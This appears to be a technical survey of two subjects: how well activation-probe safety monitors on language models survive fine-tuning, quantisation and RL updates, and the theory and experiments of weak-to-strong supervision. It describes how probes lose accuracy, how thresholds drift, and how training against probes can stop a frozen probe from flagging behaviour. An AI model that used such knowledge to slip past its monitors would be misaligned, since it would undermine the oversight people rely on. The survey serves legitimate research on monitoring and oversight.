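In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at layers 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24, then applied them unchanged to updated versions of each model. Duan measured the probes' AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

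Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits, barely affected the probes. Fine-tuning with LoRA lowered the AUC by a median of 0.037, and 43% of the probes lost at least 0.05. QLoRA, which trains a LoRA update on top of quantised weights, lowered it by a median of 0.057. The property being monitored also mattered a great deal. This table covers all the updates, including quantisation:

| Probe for | Median AUC before | Median change | Lost at least 0.05 | Ended below 0.70 |
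|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | 28% |
| Harmful prompts | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | 4% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | 4% |
| Requests to refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | 0% |

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found much better transfer after heavier training. Each base model had two successors: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model made by SFT on 800,000 examples curated with DeepSeek-R1. The probes separated unsafe requests from safe ones that use the same alarming words. In the table, "refitted" means a new probe trained on the successor, and the angle is the rotation of the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one.

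| Base model (typical layer) | AUC on base | Reasoning model: frozen / refitted | Angle | Chat model: frozen / refitted | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (18) | 0.878 | 0.875 / 0.881 | 35° | 0.872 / 0.899 | 34° |
| Llama-3.1-8B (17) | 0.908 | 0.897 / 0.930 | 35° | 0.925 / 0.948 | 24° |
| Qwen2.5-14B (40) | 0.899 | 0.903 / 0.923 | 31° | 0.926 / 0.951 | 17° |
| Qwen2.5-32B (43) | 0.931 | 0.942 / 0.958 | 31° | 0.938 / 0.948 | 17° |

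The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. Tsatsos used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and Duan used the same dataset for the most stable probe, which detects requests that a model should refuse. Tsatsos chose the best layer for each probe, whereas Duan averaged over a fixed grid of layers. The most reasonable reading is that probes for a broad property at a well-chosen layer often survive fine-tuning, while probes for a narrow one, such as whether a text contains personal information, often don't.

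The large rotations are also consistent with the margin condition. A rotation of 30° is ten times the safe limit in the worked example, but much of it can be perpendicular to w, and a high AUC requires only that unsafe prompts still tend to score higher than safe ones.

Tests of other probes and directions gave mixed results:

- Shrivastava and Holtzman, in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025), used probes to predict information that a chat model refuses to state. Probes from the base model often matched those trained on the chat model, for example on facts about countries, but some were much worse on political figures and invented names.
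- *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) took the direction that controls refusal in a base model and used it to steer the post-trained versions. It had only limited effect there.
- A sparse autoencoder is a dictionary of features learned from a model's activations. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested one at layers 12 to 16 of Gemma. The base model's dictionary reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.98 after further training on chat data.

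Reinforcement learning can leave a probe's performance almost unchanged, which fits the small feature rotations measured after RLVR. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that the probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. But in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a frozen probe's score fell steadily from 0.864 to 0.714 during reinforcement learning on a coding reward. A developer therefore can't assume that a probe will keep working after RLVR.

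### A stable ranking with a broken threshold

A deployed probe needs a threshold as well as a good ranking. Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution and the developer sets the threshold to flag 1% of them, which is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If further training raises every score by one standard deviation, the probe flags 9% of benign prompts. The AUC doesn't change, because the scores of harmful prompts have risen by the same amount.

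Shire and Kim found this pattern in public models. They set thresholds at a 1% false-positive rate and tested them after 16 model updates, two of which they also tested on a second dataset. In 10 of the 18 tests the false-positive rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by more than half. No AUC changed by more than 0.006.

| Update (layer) | False-positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts flagged | AUC |
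|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base → chat (12) | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base → SFT (14) | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B → Llama-3.1-8B (14) | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Tulu-3-8B, preference-tuned → final (14) | 0.9 | 83% → 81% | 0.987 → 0.987 |
| Mistral-7B chat v0.1 → v0.2 (16) | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The multipliers are averages over many random splits of the benign prompts. In the first row, the average rate rose from 1.01% before the update to 15.12% after. The last row is the most dangerous for a monitor because the probe missed most harmful prompts after the update, even though its AUC was still excellent. The OLMo-2 update also changed the prompt format, so the new weights may not explain all of that shift.

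Tsatsos's results show the same problem. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models.

### Which layers move most

A probe on layer 15 depends only on the weights up to layer 15. If a developer trains only later layers, the probe's features for any given text do not change, so the theorem still holds and every verdict stays the same. When all the layers train, changes tend to be larger in layers closer to the output.

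*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) measured how much fine-tuning changed activations at seven depths, in 240 runs on 15 models with up to 6.9 billion weights. The change increased towards the output in 189 of 190 runs with standard training. The final layer accounted for 41% of the total change across the seven depths in BERT-base, 47% in Pythia-160M, and 98% or more in GPT-2 and OPT-125M.

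Larger updates to later layers are only part of the explanation for this pattern. When Billa rescaled each layer's update to the same size relative to its weights, the pattern survived in 10 of 12 cases for BERT, GPT-2 and OPT, but in only 2 of 8 for Pythia and CodeGen, whose attention and feed-forward parts work in parallel. At about 1.3 billion weights, it survived in both kinds of model when they were trained on next-word prediction.

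Billa's runs did not include instruction tuning or RLHF, but two studies of more typical fine-tuning show the same general pattern. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the CKA between OLMo2-32B's representations before and after SFT stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the layers, across four models.

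This is a reason to put a probe in the middle of the network, but it doesn't guarantee that the probe will keep working. These measures ignore rotation, and Duan found that LoRA damaged probes at most depths, with the worst damage from QLoRA around the middle layers. The pattern can also reverse for safety training. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) counted how many sparse-autoencoder features SFT switched on or off. SFT on WildJailbreak, a safety dataset, switched three times as many features at layer 7 as at layer 22, and this was the only task that changed more features at layer 7.

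### Keeping, repairing or refitting the probe

The developer can keep the old probe without refitting it, but has to test it again on the updated model. With 1,000 independent labelled examples not used to fit the probe or train the model, the measured error is within 4.3 percentage points of the true error with 95% probability. This bound doesn't depend on the number of features. The examples can predate the update as long as their labels still apply.

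If only the threshold has moved, known benign prompts are enough to fix it. Shire and Kim reset it using the new scores of 1,000 stored prompts, which brought the false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Resetting the threshold doesn't guarantee the old detection rate. After the Mistral base-to-chat update, the probe flagged 35% of harmful prompts at the new threshold, down from 40% originally.

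Another repair needs no labels. The developer runs the same texts through both models and fits a linear map from the new features back to the old ones. Duan found that this repaired all 111 cases that needed it, counting a case as repaired if it regained at least half the lost AUC or rose back above 0.70. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes on small models fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps of further training, and that a map fitted on about 7,000 pairs of activations fully restored them. A pure rotation recovered only about half the loss. That result limits a related idea in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), where the probe's inputs are each example's similarities to a fixed set of reference examples. With cosine similarity, those inputs don't change if all the features rotate together,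 but they can change under other kinds of drift. Mapping features back may also leave the probe's threshold wrong. With one common type of map, Shire and Kim found false-positive rates that were too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5 in every model they tested.

Refitting trains a new w and b on the updated model's features. The original theorem then applies again, now to the fixed map h′, provided the labelled examples are independent of the data used to train the model further. Refitting requires access to the new model's activations, labelled examples of both classes, and separate examples for setting the threshold and testing the result. Tsatsos used 450 labelled prompts, and Shire and Kim used 3,200 for each of their original probes.

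Refitting a probe shouldn't usually take more labels than fitting the first one did. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that truth probes on the OLMo-3 models made fewer errors after post-training at every number of labels tested. Getting valid labels may be harder. The developer can reuse labels for whether a prompt asks for something harmful, since they don't depend on the model. But a deception probe may need new responses and new labels after every update, because whether the model is being deceptive can change with training.

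In 42 of Duan's test cases, refitting recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, which suggests that the information had mostly moved rather than disappeared. But in the coding experiment, a probe refitted at each checkpoint still fell from 0.864 to 0.792, and refitting recovered only about half the loss. If training rewards a model for changing the probe's input, the frozen probe can stop flagging the behaviour even when the information is still there. This happened in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), where freshly fitted probes still separated harmful from benign inputs.

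Ordinary training can also remove information that earlier training had made easy to read. Dingeto trained Pythia-160M with an extra loss that made certain words in the recent text readable by a linear probe, then continued training without that loss. The AUC of newly fitted probes fell from 0.98 to 0.83 within 250 steps and to 0.79 after 2,000, close to the 0.77 of a model never trained with the extra loss. Applying the loss on every tenth step kept the AUC at 0.85.

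## Weak-to-strong supervision: the misfit theorem

Weak-to-strong supervision trains the strong model itself, unlike fitting a probe. The weak model, or teacher, learns a task from correct labels and then labels new inputs. The strong model, or student, trains only on the teacher's labels. The teacher stands in for people supervising an AI system more capable than they are. Charikar and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the student is more accurate than the teacher by at least a measurable amount.

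### The theorem and its proof

Let g(x) be the true function, t(x) the teacher's label and s(x) the trained student's output, all of them numbers. Let d(a, b) be the mean squared difference between two functions over the inputs. The misfit is d(s, t), the student's remaining error on the teacher's own labels. The theorem is

d(s, g) ≤ d(t, g) − d(s, t).

So the student's true error is at most the teacher's true error minus the misfit. A developer could measure the misfit without correct labels, even on a task whose answers nobody can check.

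The proof treats training as a projection of the teacher onto V, the set of functions the student can reach. The trained student is the function in V closest to the teacher.

1. V is convex, as it is for linear heads on the same features h(x). This is where fixed features enter, because the average of two functions that use different features may lie outside V.
2. No function in V is closer to t than s is. This requires exact minimisation over the whole distribution of inputs.
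3. The true function g is in V, which is realizability. By convexity, V then also contains s + a(g − s) for every a between 0 and 1, which is the straight line from the student to the truth.
4. Moving a little way along that line can't bring the student closer to the teacher. Expanding the square gives 2a·E[(g − s)(s − t)] + a²·d(s, g) ≥ 0, where E is the average over inputs. Dividing by a and letting a shrink to zero leaves E[(g − s)(s − t)] ≥ 0.
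5. For any three functions, d(t, g) = d(s, g) + d(s, t) + 2E[(g − s)(s − t)]. This is where squared loss enters. The last term is not negative, so dropping it gives the theorem.

The proof assumes nothing about the teacher. It uses fixed features only to make V convex, so any other convex class would work. The equation in step 5 holds for every network, whatever the training method. Full fine-tuning can therefore break the guarantee only by making E[(g − s)(s − t)] negative. The student becomes worse than the teacher when that term falls below minus half the misfit.

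The result is stronger for linear heads. The line through s and g stays inside V in both directions, so the term in step 4 is zero and the gain equals the misfit.

### Dropping one assumption at a time

Suppose there are two equally likely inputs, and write a function as its pair of outputs. The truth is (1, 1), and the student can learn only functions that give both inputs the same output. If the teacher's labels are (2, 1), the teacher's error is 0.5. The student learns (1.5, 1.5), which has a misfit of 0.25 and a true error of 0.25, as the theorem requires. Each of the other rows in the table breaks one assumption.

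| Assumption dropped | Truth | Student can reach | Weak labels | Student | Weak error minus misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | Equal outputs | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Convexity | (1, 1) | Only (1, 1) and (3, 1) | (2.1, 1) | (3, 1) | 0.2 | 2 |
| Realizability | (1, 0) | Equal outputs | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Exact minimisation | (1, 1) | Equal outputs | (2, 1) | (0, 0), untrained | −2 | 1 |
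| Squared loss (absolute error instead) | (1, 1) | Equal outputs | (2, 1) | (2, 2), one of several minimisers | 0 | 1 |

The convexity row matters most for full fine-tuning. The student chooses (3, 1) over the truth, (1, 1), because (3, 1) is slightly closer to the labels, with a squared distance of 0.405 against 0.605. The student's error is therefore 2, more than three times the teacher's 0.605. If the student could also reach every weighted average of (1, 1) and (3, 1), it would match the labels exactly and do no worse than the teacher.

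A large misfit is not good in itself. An untrained student disagrees with the teacher a great deal, but only because it has learned nothing.

A student that can represent every function also gains nothing. It copies the labels (2, 1), so its misfit is zero and the theorem bounds its error only by the teacher's 0.5. The theorem guarantees a gain only when the student can represent the true function but can't represent some of the teacher's mistakes.

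So two equally accurate teachers can produce students with very different accuracy. With the equal-outputs student and the truth at (1, 1), labels of (2, 0) and (2, 2) both have an error of 1, but the student corrects the first pair to (1, 1) and copies the second. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves in general that the inner products of several teachers' errors, which include each error's size, don't determine how well a linear student will do. Xue and colleagues similarly object that the misfit theorem leaves out the teacher's representation, which affects the teacher's mistakes.

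### Limited data and imperfect features

Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for a student trained on n weak labels whose features can't express the truth exactly. Let ε be the true error of the best function the student can reach. If all outputs are bounded, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

student's error ≤ weak error − misfit + O(√ε) + O((C/n)^(1/4)) + O((log(1/δ)/n)^(1/4)),

where C measures how rich the class of heads is.

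Halving the two terms that contain n takes sixteen times as many labels. The proof uses convexity a second time here to show that a student whose misfit is nearly minimal must be close to the exact minimiser. Without convexity, two very different functions can fit the labels almost equally well. For example, in the convexity row of the table, changing the first label from 2.1 to 1.9 would switch the student from (3, 1) to (1, 1) and reduce its error from 2 to 0.

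The √ε term can be large even when the features are good. Suppose the best reachable function in the first row of the table had an error of 0.01. Even with unlimited data, the proof's error terms would total about 0.26, which is more than the misfit.

A linear head allows a tighter bound. Li and Cai's exact formula for linear students implies a gain of at least misfit − 2√(ε × misfit), which is 0.15 in the same example. This guarantees a positive gain whenever the misfit is more than four times ε.

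However, ε depends on the ground truth, so a developer can't calculate it from the weak labels. Li and Cai construct two tasks with the same inputs, teacher and student. The misfit is 1 in both, but the student's error is 3 lower than the teacher's in one task and 1 higher in the other. A developer couldn't distinguish the two tasks with any amount of unlabelled data. The developer can therefore use the misfit to measure the gain without correct labels only if they already have good reason to believe that realizability holds. Otherwise, they need some correct labels.

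### Lazy full fine-tuning

The theorem extends to full fine-tuning when training is lazy. The linearised models also form a convex class, so the same proof applies with the gradients ∇f(w₀, x) in place of h(x). Realizability now means that some linear function of the gradients equals the difference between the true and pretrained outputs. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) makes the same substitution to connect its theory of weak and strong linear regression to wide networks.

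A real network only approximates its linearised version. Suppose that its outputs differ from those of the best linearised student by a root-mean-square distance τ. By the triangle inequality, the theorem still holds if we add

2√2 · τ · √(weak error) + 2τ²

to the right-hand side, with the misfit measured on the real network. For a weak error of 0.5 and a misfit of 0.25, this exceeds the misfit once τ passes about 0.11. The teacher's own root-mean-square error is 0.71, so the approximation has to be quite good before the theorem guarantees any gain.

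The gain can also disappear when the approximation is excellent. The linearised class contains every function that training only the pretrained linear head on frozen features could reach, and usually many more. A larger class lets the student match the teacher at least as closely, so the misfit shrinks or stays the same.

The two-coordinate network from earlier, f = v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), shows this. Let the inputs be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and start all three weights at 10, so both outputs are 100. The true value is 101 for both inputs and the teacher's labels are 102 and 101, which is the first row of the table shifted up by 100. With frozen features, training moves the head v to 10.15, both outputs become 101.5, and the error is 0.25. If we train all the weights, none has to move by more than about 1%, so training is lazy. But the network now fits both labels and has the teacher's full error of 0.5.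 The theorem holds in both cases, but its guaranteed gain falls from 0.25 to zero with full training because the student can then represent the teacher's mistake.

The larger class makes realizability easier to satisfy but weakens the finite-sample bound. A linearised language model has billions of parameters, usually far more than there are weak labels, so it can often fit all of them. The student may still disagree with the teacher on new inputs and even outperform it, as in Wu and Sahai's linear model. But unless something limits how far the weights move, C is likely to be too large for the misfit theorem's bound to be useful.

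Stopping early can recover some of the gain. In the two-coordinate network, the initial NTK is 200 between an input and itself and 100 between the two inputs. Gradient descent therefore learns what the labels have in common three times as fast as their difference, which is the part that is wrong. If the features start at 100 and the head at 1, the outputs are the same but the ratio of these speeds is 20,001 to 1. Training that stops after learning the common part but before learning the difference then ends close to the frozen-feature answer, even though every weight is trainable.

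The misfit theorem doesn't cover an early-stopped student, because training ends before the student reaches the minimiser. Li and Cai's formula covers any student whose outputs depend linearly on the labels, including kernel regression with a penalty and early-stopped gradient descent on a linear model. If the student's initial output is zero, its final error is the part of the teacher's error that it learns, minus the part of the truth that it would have failed to learn from correct labels. These parts can cancel, so some underfitting can help. In a similar linearised setting, *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows that a student can beat its teacher by compensating for the teacher's lack of regularisation (penalties that keep a model simple). Li and Cai's formula doesn't apply to ordinary nonlinear fine-tuning, because the student's outputs no longer depend linearly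 on the labels.

### What the experiments tested

Charikar and colleagues kept the representation frozen in all their experiments. In the synthetic experiments, they pretrained a two-layer teacher and an eight-layer student on ten tasks, froze the features, and trained new heads for 100 more tasks. The gain was almost exactly equal to the misfit. This follows algebraically for linear heads when the features are good enough, so the result mainly shows that ε and the sampling error were small. It provides no evidence about networks whose features change during fine-tuning.

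They then swapped the roles, so that the eight-layer network taught the two-layer one. The misfit now matched how much accuracy the student lost relative to its teacher, because disagreeing with a nearly perfect teacher is nearly the same as being wrong. The same reversal happened without swapping the networks when they cut pretraining to five tasks with 250 examples each, because the smaller network learned the better representation from so little data. A developer who assumed that the larger model must be the stronger one would have interpreted the student's loss of accuracy as a gain.

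They also predicted molecular properties, such as solubility, with linear heads on a pretrained 12-layer transformer, using eight smaller transformers as teachers. The theorem suggests choosing the student for which weak error minus misfit is lowest.

| Dataset | Lowest weak error minus misfit | That student's true error | Best student's true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 0.90 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
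| ESOL | −0.89 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| FreeSolv | −0.16 | 5.00 | 3.84 |

The rule picked the best of the eight students on two of the three datasets. But weak error minus misfit failed as an upper bound, because the student's average error was higher than this value in all 24 combinations of teacher and dataset. The value was sometimes negative. Charikar and colleagues conclude that the theorem's error terms were not negligible. Even with frozen features and a convex class, the misfit was more useful for ranking students than for guaranteeing their accuracy. Their tests on essay scores and French reviews also used linear heads on frozen language models.

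In one synthetic experiment, Charikar and colleagues made the class non-convex by adding a fixed nonlinear function (tanh, ReLU or sigmoid) after the linear head. The gain still closely tracked the misfit, and they suggest that the result may hold more generally. But this is a mild departure from convexity, because the features stayed frozen and the student still learned a single linear function. The experiment therefore could not test the main problem with full fine-tuning, which is that different members of the class use different features.

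### Classification and other losses

Language models output probabilities, and developers usually train them with cross-entropy, not squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju extended the theorem in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*. They use Bregman divergences, which measure how far a convex function ψ at one point lies above its tangent at another:

D(a, b) = ψ(a) − ψ(b) − ψ′(b)(a − b).

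Taking ψ(a) = a² gives the squared error, and another choice of ψ gives the KL divergence. Projection onto a convex set obeys the same kind of inequality for all of them, so

D(truth, student) ≤ D(truth, teacher) − D(student, teacher).

The theorem requires the student to minimise KL(student, teacher), the reverse KL, whereas standard cross-entropy training minimises KL(teacher, student). The order of the arguments matters because KL divergence is not symmetric.

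Freezing the features also no longer guarantees that the set of predictors is convex. A linear classifier passes v·h(x) through a sigmoid to get a probability, and the average of two sigmoids is generally not a sigmoid. For example, if one feature takes the values 1 and 2 and two heads have weights 0 and 4, their average probabilities are 0.741 and 0.750. A single head that gives 0.741 at the first value would give 0.891 at the second.

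Mulgund and Pabbaraju get around this by making the student a weighted average of k classifiers and training them together. The theorem then holds with an extra error of order 1/√k, or √(c/k) with c classes, provided that the truth is realizable and regularisation keeps the probabilities away from 0 and 1. The argument doesn't require the k classifiers to be linear heads. In principle, they could be k whole fine-tuned networks, in which case the features would not have to be fixed. But the developer would have to find a nearly optimal mixture, which is a non-convex problem even for linear heads. Averaging may also protect the student only by letting it copy the teacher, as the (3, 1) example shows.

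Their experiments used 100 heads on frozen GPT-2 and image models. Students with larger misfit generally had lower test loss, but the misfit was consistently larger than the gain. The main reason they give is that realizability failed, since even students trained on correct labels had substantial test loss. When they replaced the truth with the best strong model's predictions, the misfit matched the gain more closely.

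Standard cross-entropy training has a misfit theorem of its own when the features are frozen. At the minimum, the average of (t − s)·h is zero, where t and s are now probabilities. If the truth is also a sigmoid of a linear function of h, a short calculation gives

KL(student, truth) = KL(teacher, truth) − KL(teacher, student).

This also covers lazy fine-tuning, with gradients in place of h and the starting output as an offset. But it measures error in the opposite direction from the usual test loss, and a gain in one direction doesn't guarantee a gain in the other. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for regression, where this direction needs an extra assumption about the models' confidence.

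*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) improves the dependence on sample size from a fourth root to a square root for classification with reverse KL. Yao, Yang and colleagues still assume a fixed representation and a convex class, and they acknowledge that these assumptions may not hold for deployed language models.

They also prove a limit on the gain that needs neither assumption. The student's error can be lower than the teacher's by at most a constant times the square root of the misfit between them. For squared loss, the triangle inequality gives a similar limit. If the teacher's error is 0.5 and the misfit is 0.25, the student's error must be at least 0.04. This limit applies to full fine-tuning, so a student that closely imitates its teacher can't be much better than it. *From Linear to Nonlinear* describes a related danger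 when features are trained: too much training on weak labels can undo an early gain.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, go furthest in removing assumptions. Their bound requires neither convexity nor realizability, and averages over the randomness in training both models. For squared loss it is

student's error ≤ weak error − misfit + 2√(student's error) · √R.

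R is the mean squared distance between the student's prediction and the average prediction of all the teachers that could have produced that student. If the student has learned what those teachers have in common and none of their individual mistakes, R is zero and the student improves on its teacher by the full misfit.

This bound applies to full fine-tuning, but it guarantees a gain only if R is small. If the teacher is fixed, R equals the misfit, and the bound reduces to

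√(student's error) ≤ √(weak error) + √misfit.

That is just the triangle inequality, and it allows the student to be much worse than the teacher. The student that chose (3, 1) satisfies it with equality, since √2 = √0.605 + √0.405. Xu and colleagues prove that R vanishes in one example, a very wide student with a random, fixed first layer, trained by penalised regression.

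## Weak-to-strong supervision when the strong model's features are trained

The misfit theorem relies on a convex class, which frozen features provide, but the experiment that founded this line of research trained every weight. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4-family base models spanning seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute on 22 language-classification datasets, chess puzzles, and the comparison data behind ChatGPT's reward models. For each task, they fine-tuned a small model on true labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels.

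They measured the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the same student trained on true labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. On the language tasks, students recovered more than 20% even when they were far larger than their teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. On reward modelling they usually recovered only about 10%. That result deserves more weight than its size suggests, because reward modelling is the task closest to how developers actually align models.

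### What weak labels do to the features

Burns and colleagues repeated some of the language experiments with linear heads on frozen features, for both teacher and student. Accuracy was lower than with full fine-tuning, but the trends were similar enough that the researchers used linear heads to try out new methods quickly.

To measure how much of the difference came from the features, they also trained on true labels. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear head averaged 72% and full fine-tuning averaged 82%. The pretrained final-layer features did not represent the right answers linearly, at least not well enough for a head to learn them from the available labels. Realizability, which the misfit theorem needs, was therefore a poor assumption for linear heads on these tasks.

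Next, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model on weak labels and then trained a new linear head on true labels. This head averaged 78%, which closes 60% of the gap between 72% and 82%. The head that scored 72% was also trained on true labels, so the improvement came from the features. Fine-tuning had made the right answers easier for a linear head to extract, even though some of the weak labels were wrong.

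The new head was also noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers after ordinary training on weak labels. So the features contained information that the student's output layer wasn't using, much as Kirichenko and colleagues found when they retrained the last layer of biased image classifiers. But developers can't use this procedure directly, because the new head needs true labels, which are missing in the tasks weak supervision is meant for. Burns and colleagues suggest using weak labels to make a concept more linear and then looking for it with simpler methods.

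The experiment doesn't show how much of the change came from the labels. Some of it may have come from adapting the model to the task's text, and a control with shuffled labels could have tested this. In the reward-modelling task, training the student on the text of the answers, without preference labels, raised the recovered gap by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

Burns and colleagues tried training the head first, LoRA, and stronger weight decay, all of which limit how much fine-tuning changes the features. None improved on ordinary fine-tuning, though they should have if changing the features were mainly harmful. These were preliminary tests without careful tuning, so they are weak evidence against such methods.

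### When the student learns the teacher's mistakes

Students can start copying their teacher's errors early in training. On reward modelling, when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy on true labels often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. No example had been repeated, so this differs from ordinary overfitting. The student was learning a general rule for predicting the teacher's errors.

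Stopping training at the best point, as judged by true labels, raised the share of the performance gap recovered by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks. A developer without true labels can only stop when agreement with held-out weak labels peaks. On the language tasks, this recovered about 10 points less than the best stopping point, so it gave only around a third of the possible benefit.

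Theories with fixed features also predict that limiting the student's training can help. Medvedev and colleagues found early stopping essential for random-feature students much wider than their teachers. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* studies ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. It shows that a student trained by ridge regression on the teacher's features can't beat the teacher if the teacher's penalty was already at or above its best value.

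Burns and colleagues had more success with a confidence loss, an extra term in the objective that rewards the student for confident answers even when they differ from the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student also copied fewer of the teacher's errors.

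How much a student gains depends heavily on how easily it can copy the teacher's errors. In one test, Burns and colleagues gave the teacher a subset of the student's own frozen features, so a linear student could reproduce the teacher perfectly. The student improved very little, but it became much more accurate than its labels when they replaced the teacher's errors with the same number of random ones. In another test, with full fine-tuning, they wrote the teacher's answer into the prompt. The average share of the gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%, and was only about 5% even with the confidence loss.

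According to the misfit theorem, a larger class of functions makes copying the teacher easier. Yet in the main experiments, larger students agreed with their teachers' errors less often than smaller students did. The functions a student can represent are therefore a poor predictor of what it learns in a short training run, and a theory of full fine-tuning has to model the training itself. The result may also overstate how well students would avoid copying human supervisors' errors, because language models learn from human text and may find human mistakes much easier to predict than those of a small model.

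### A larger test on pretraining checkpoints

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how the effect develops during pretraining. They used public preference data about helpfulness and harmlessness, with 154 saved checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B as students and models of about a billion weights as teachers. Students from early checkpoints, including roughly the first 15 from Pythia, were no more accurate than their teachers. Accuracy rose with later checkpoints until the students outperformed their teachers, then fluctuated without a clear trend.

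This is good evidence that weak-to-strong gains depend on what the student learned in pretraining. It is less informative about trained features, because Yao and colleagues report accuracy for a linear head on a frozen backbone. They also found that linear-probe accuracy explained about 90% of the variation in weak-to-strong accuracy across Pythia checkpoints on the harmlessness data. Part of that relationship is expected because the probe and the student's head both use the backbone's features. Xue and colleagues' work is more relevant to full fine-tuning, because they report that their findings carried over to it.

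### What the proofs allow to change

Four theoretical papers allow the student's features to change during training. They differ in what the student has before it is trained on weak labels and in how much of the training they analyze.

| Paper | Student | What training changes | What pretraining supplies | Training covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Linear to Nonlinear* | Two-layer convolutional network | First layer | Nothing | Many steps |
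| *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Two-layer network | First layer | The direction of a hard feature | One step |
| Awano and Suzuki | Two-layer network with neurons grouped by task | First layer | A subspace that contains the target feature | Many steps |
| Yao and colleagues | One neuron | Its weight vector | A starting direction close to the truth | Many steps |

None of these proofs covers training the features and the head together for many steps. Two of the multi-step proofs analyze the reverse of linear probing, where the features are trained and the head is fixed. They therefore avoid the problem that Kumar and colleagues identified, where the head adjusts to features that have changed on some inputs but not others.

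### Learning a hard feature from easy examples

In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun study inputs made of three patches. One contains random noise and the other two contain signals that reveal the label. For a given label, an easy signal always looks the same, but a hard signal can appear as a vector ν or as its opposite, −ν. Some inputs have only easy signals, some have only hard ones, and some have one of each.

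The teacher is a linear convolutional network, which applies the same weights to every patch and adds up the results. It can't use the hard signal, because any weights that help it classify ν hurt it equally on −ν, so it does no better than guessing on inputs with only hard signals. If these make up 30% of the data, its overall error is about 15%.

The student has many filters, each followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so some filters can detect ν while others detect −ν. The student learns these filters from inputs that contain both easy and hard signals. The teacher uses the easy signal to label those inputs correctly, so the hard signal appears with a correct label often enough for the student to learn it. The student can then classify inputs that have only hard signals, where the teacher's labels are no better than chance.

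When data are scarce, the student ends up fitting every weak label, largely by memorising the noise patches. Whether it still learns the hard signal depends on

q = n·p²·‖ν‖⁴ / (σ⁴d),

where n is the number of weak labels, p is the share of inputs with both signals, σ is the noise level and d is the number of dimensions in a patch. Above one constant, the student's error on hard-only inputs shrinks exponentially as q grows. This is benign overfitting, since memorising the wrong labels does little harm on new inputs. Below another constant, overfitting is harmful, and the student's overall error is at least 0.12 times the share of hard-only inputs. The teacher's error is about 0.5 times that share, so the lower bound doesn't rule out some improvement.

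In a simulation with d = 2,000 and a teacher at 85.1% accuracy, Oh and colleagues trained one student on 75 weak labels and another on 2,000. The formula gives q = 0.5 for the first and q = 13.5 for the second. As predicted, the first student stayed close to the teacher's accuracy and the second clearly beat it. The theorem doesn't cover this simulation, because it requires d to exceed the square of the teacher's number of training examples, which would be 25 million here. The agreement suggests that the mechanism also works outside the conditions the proof requires.

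With abundant data, the student learns both signals before it memorises much noise. Oh and colleagues prove that at some point in training the student labels every training example correctly, including those the teacher got wrong, and has very small error on new inputs. In the simulation, a student with 20,000 weak labels reached almost perfect accuracy early in training, but its accuracy then fell.

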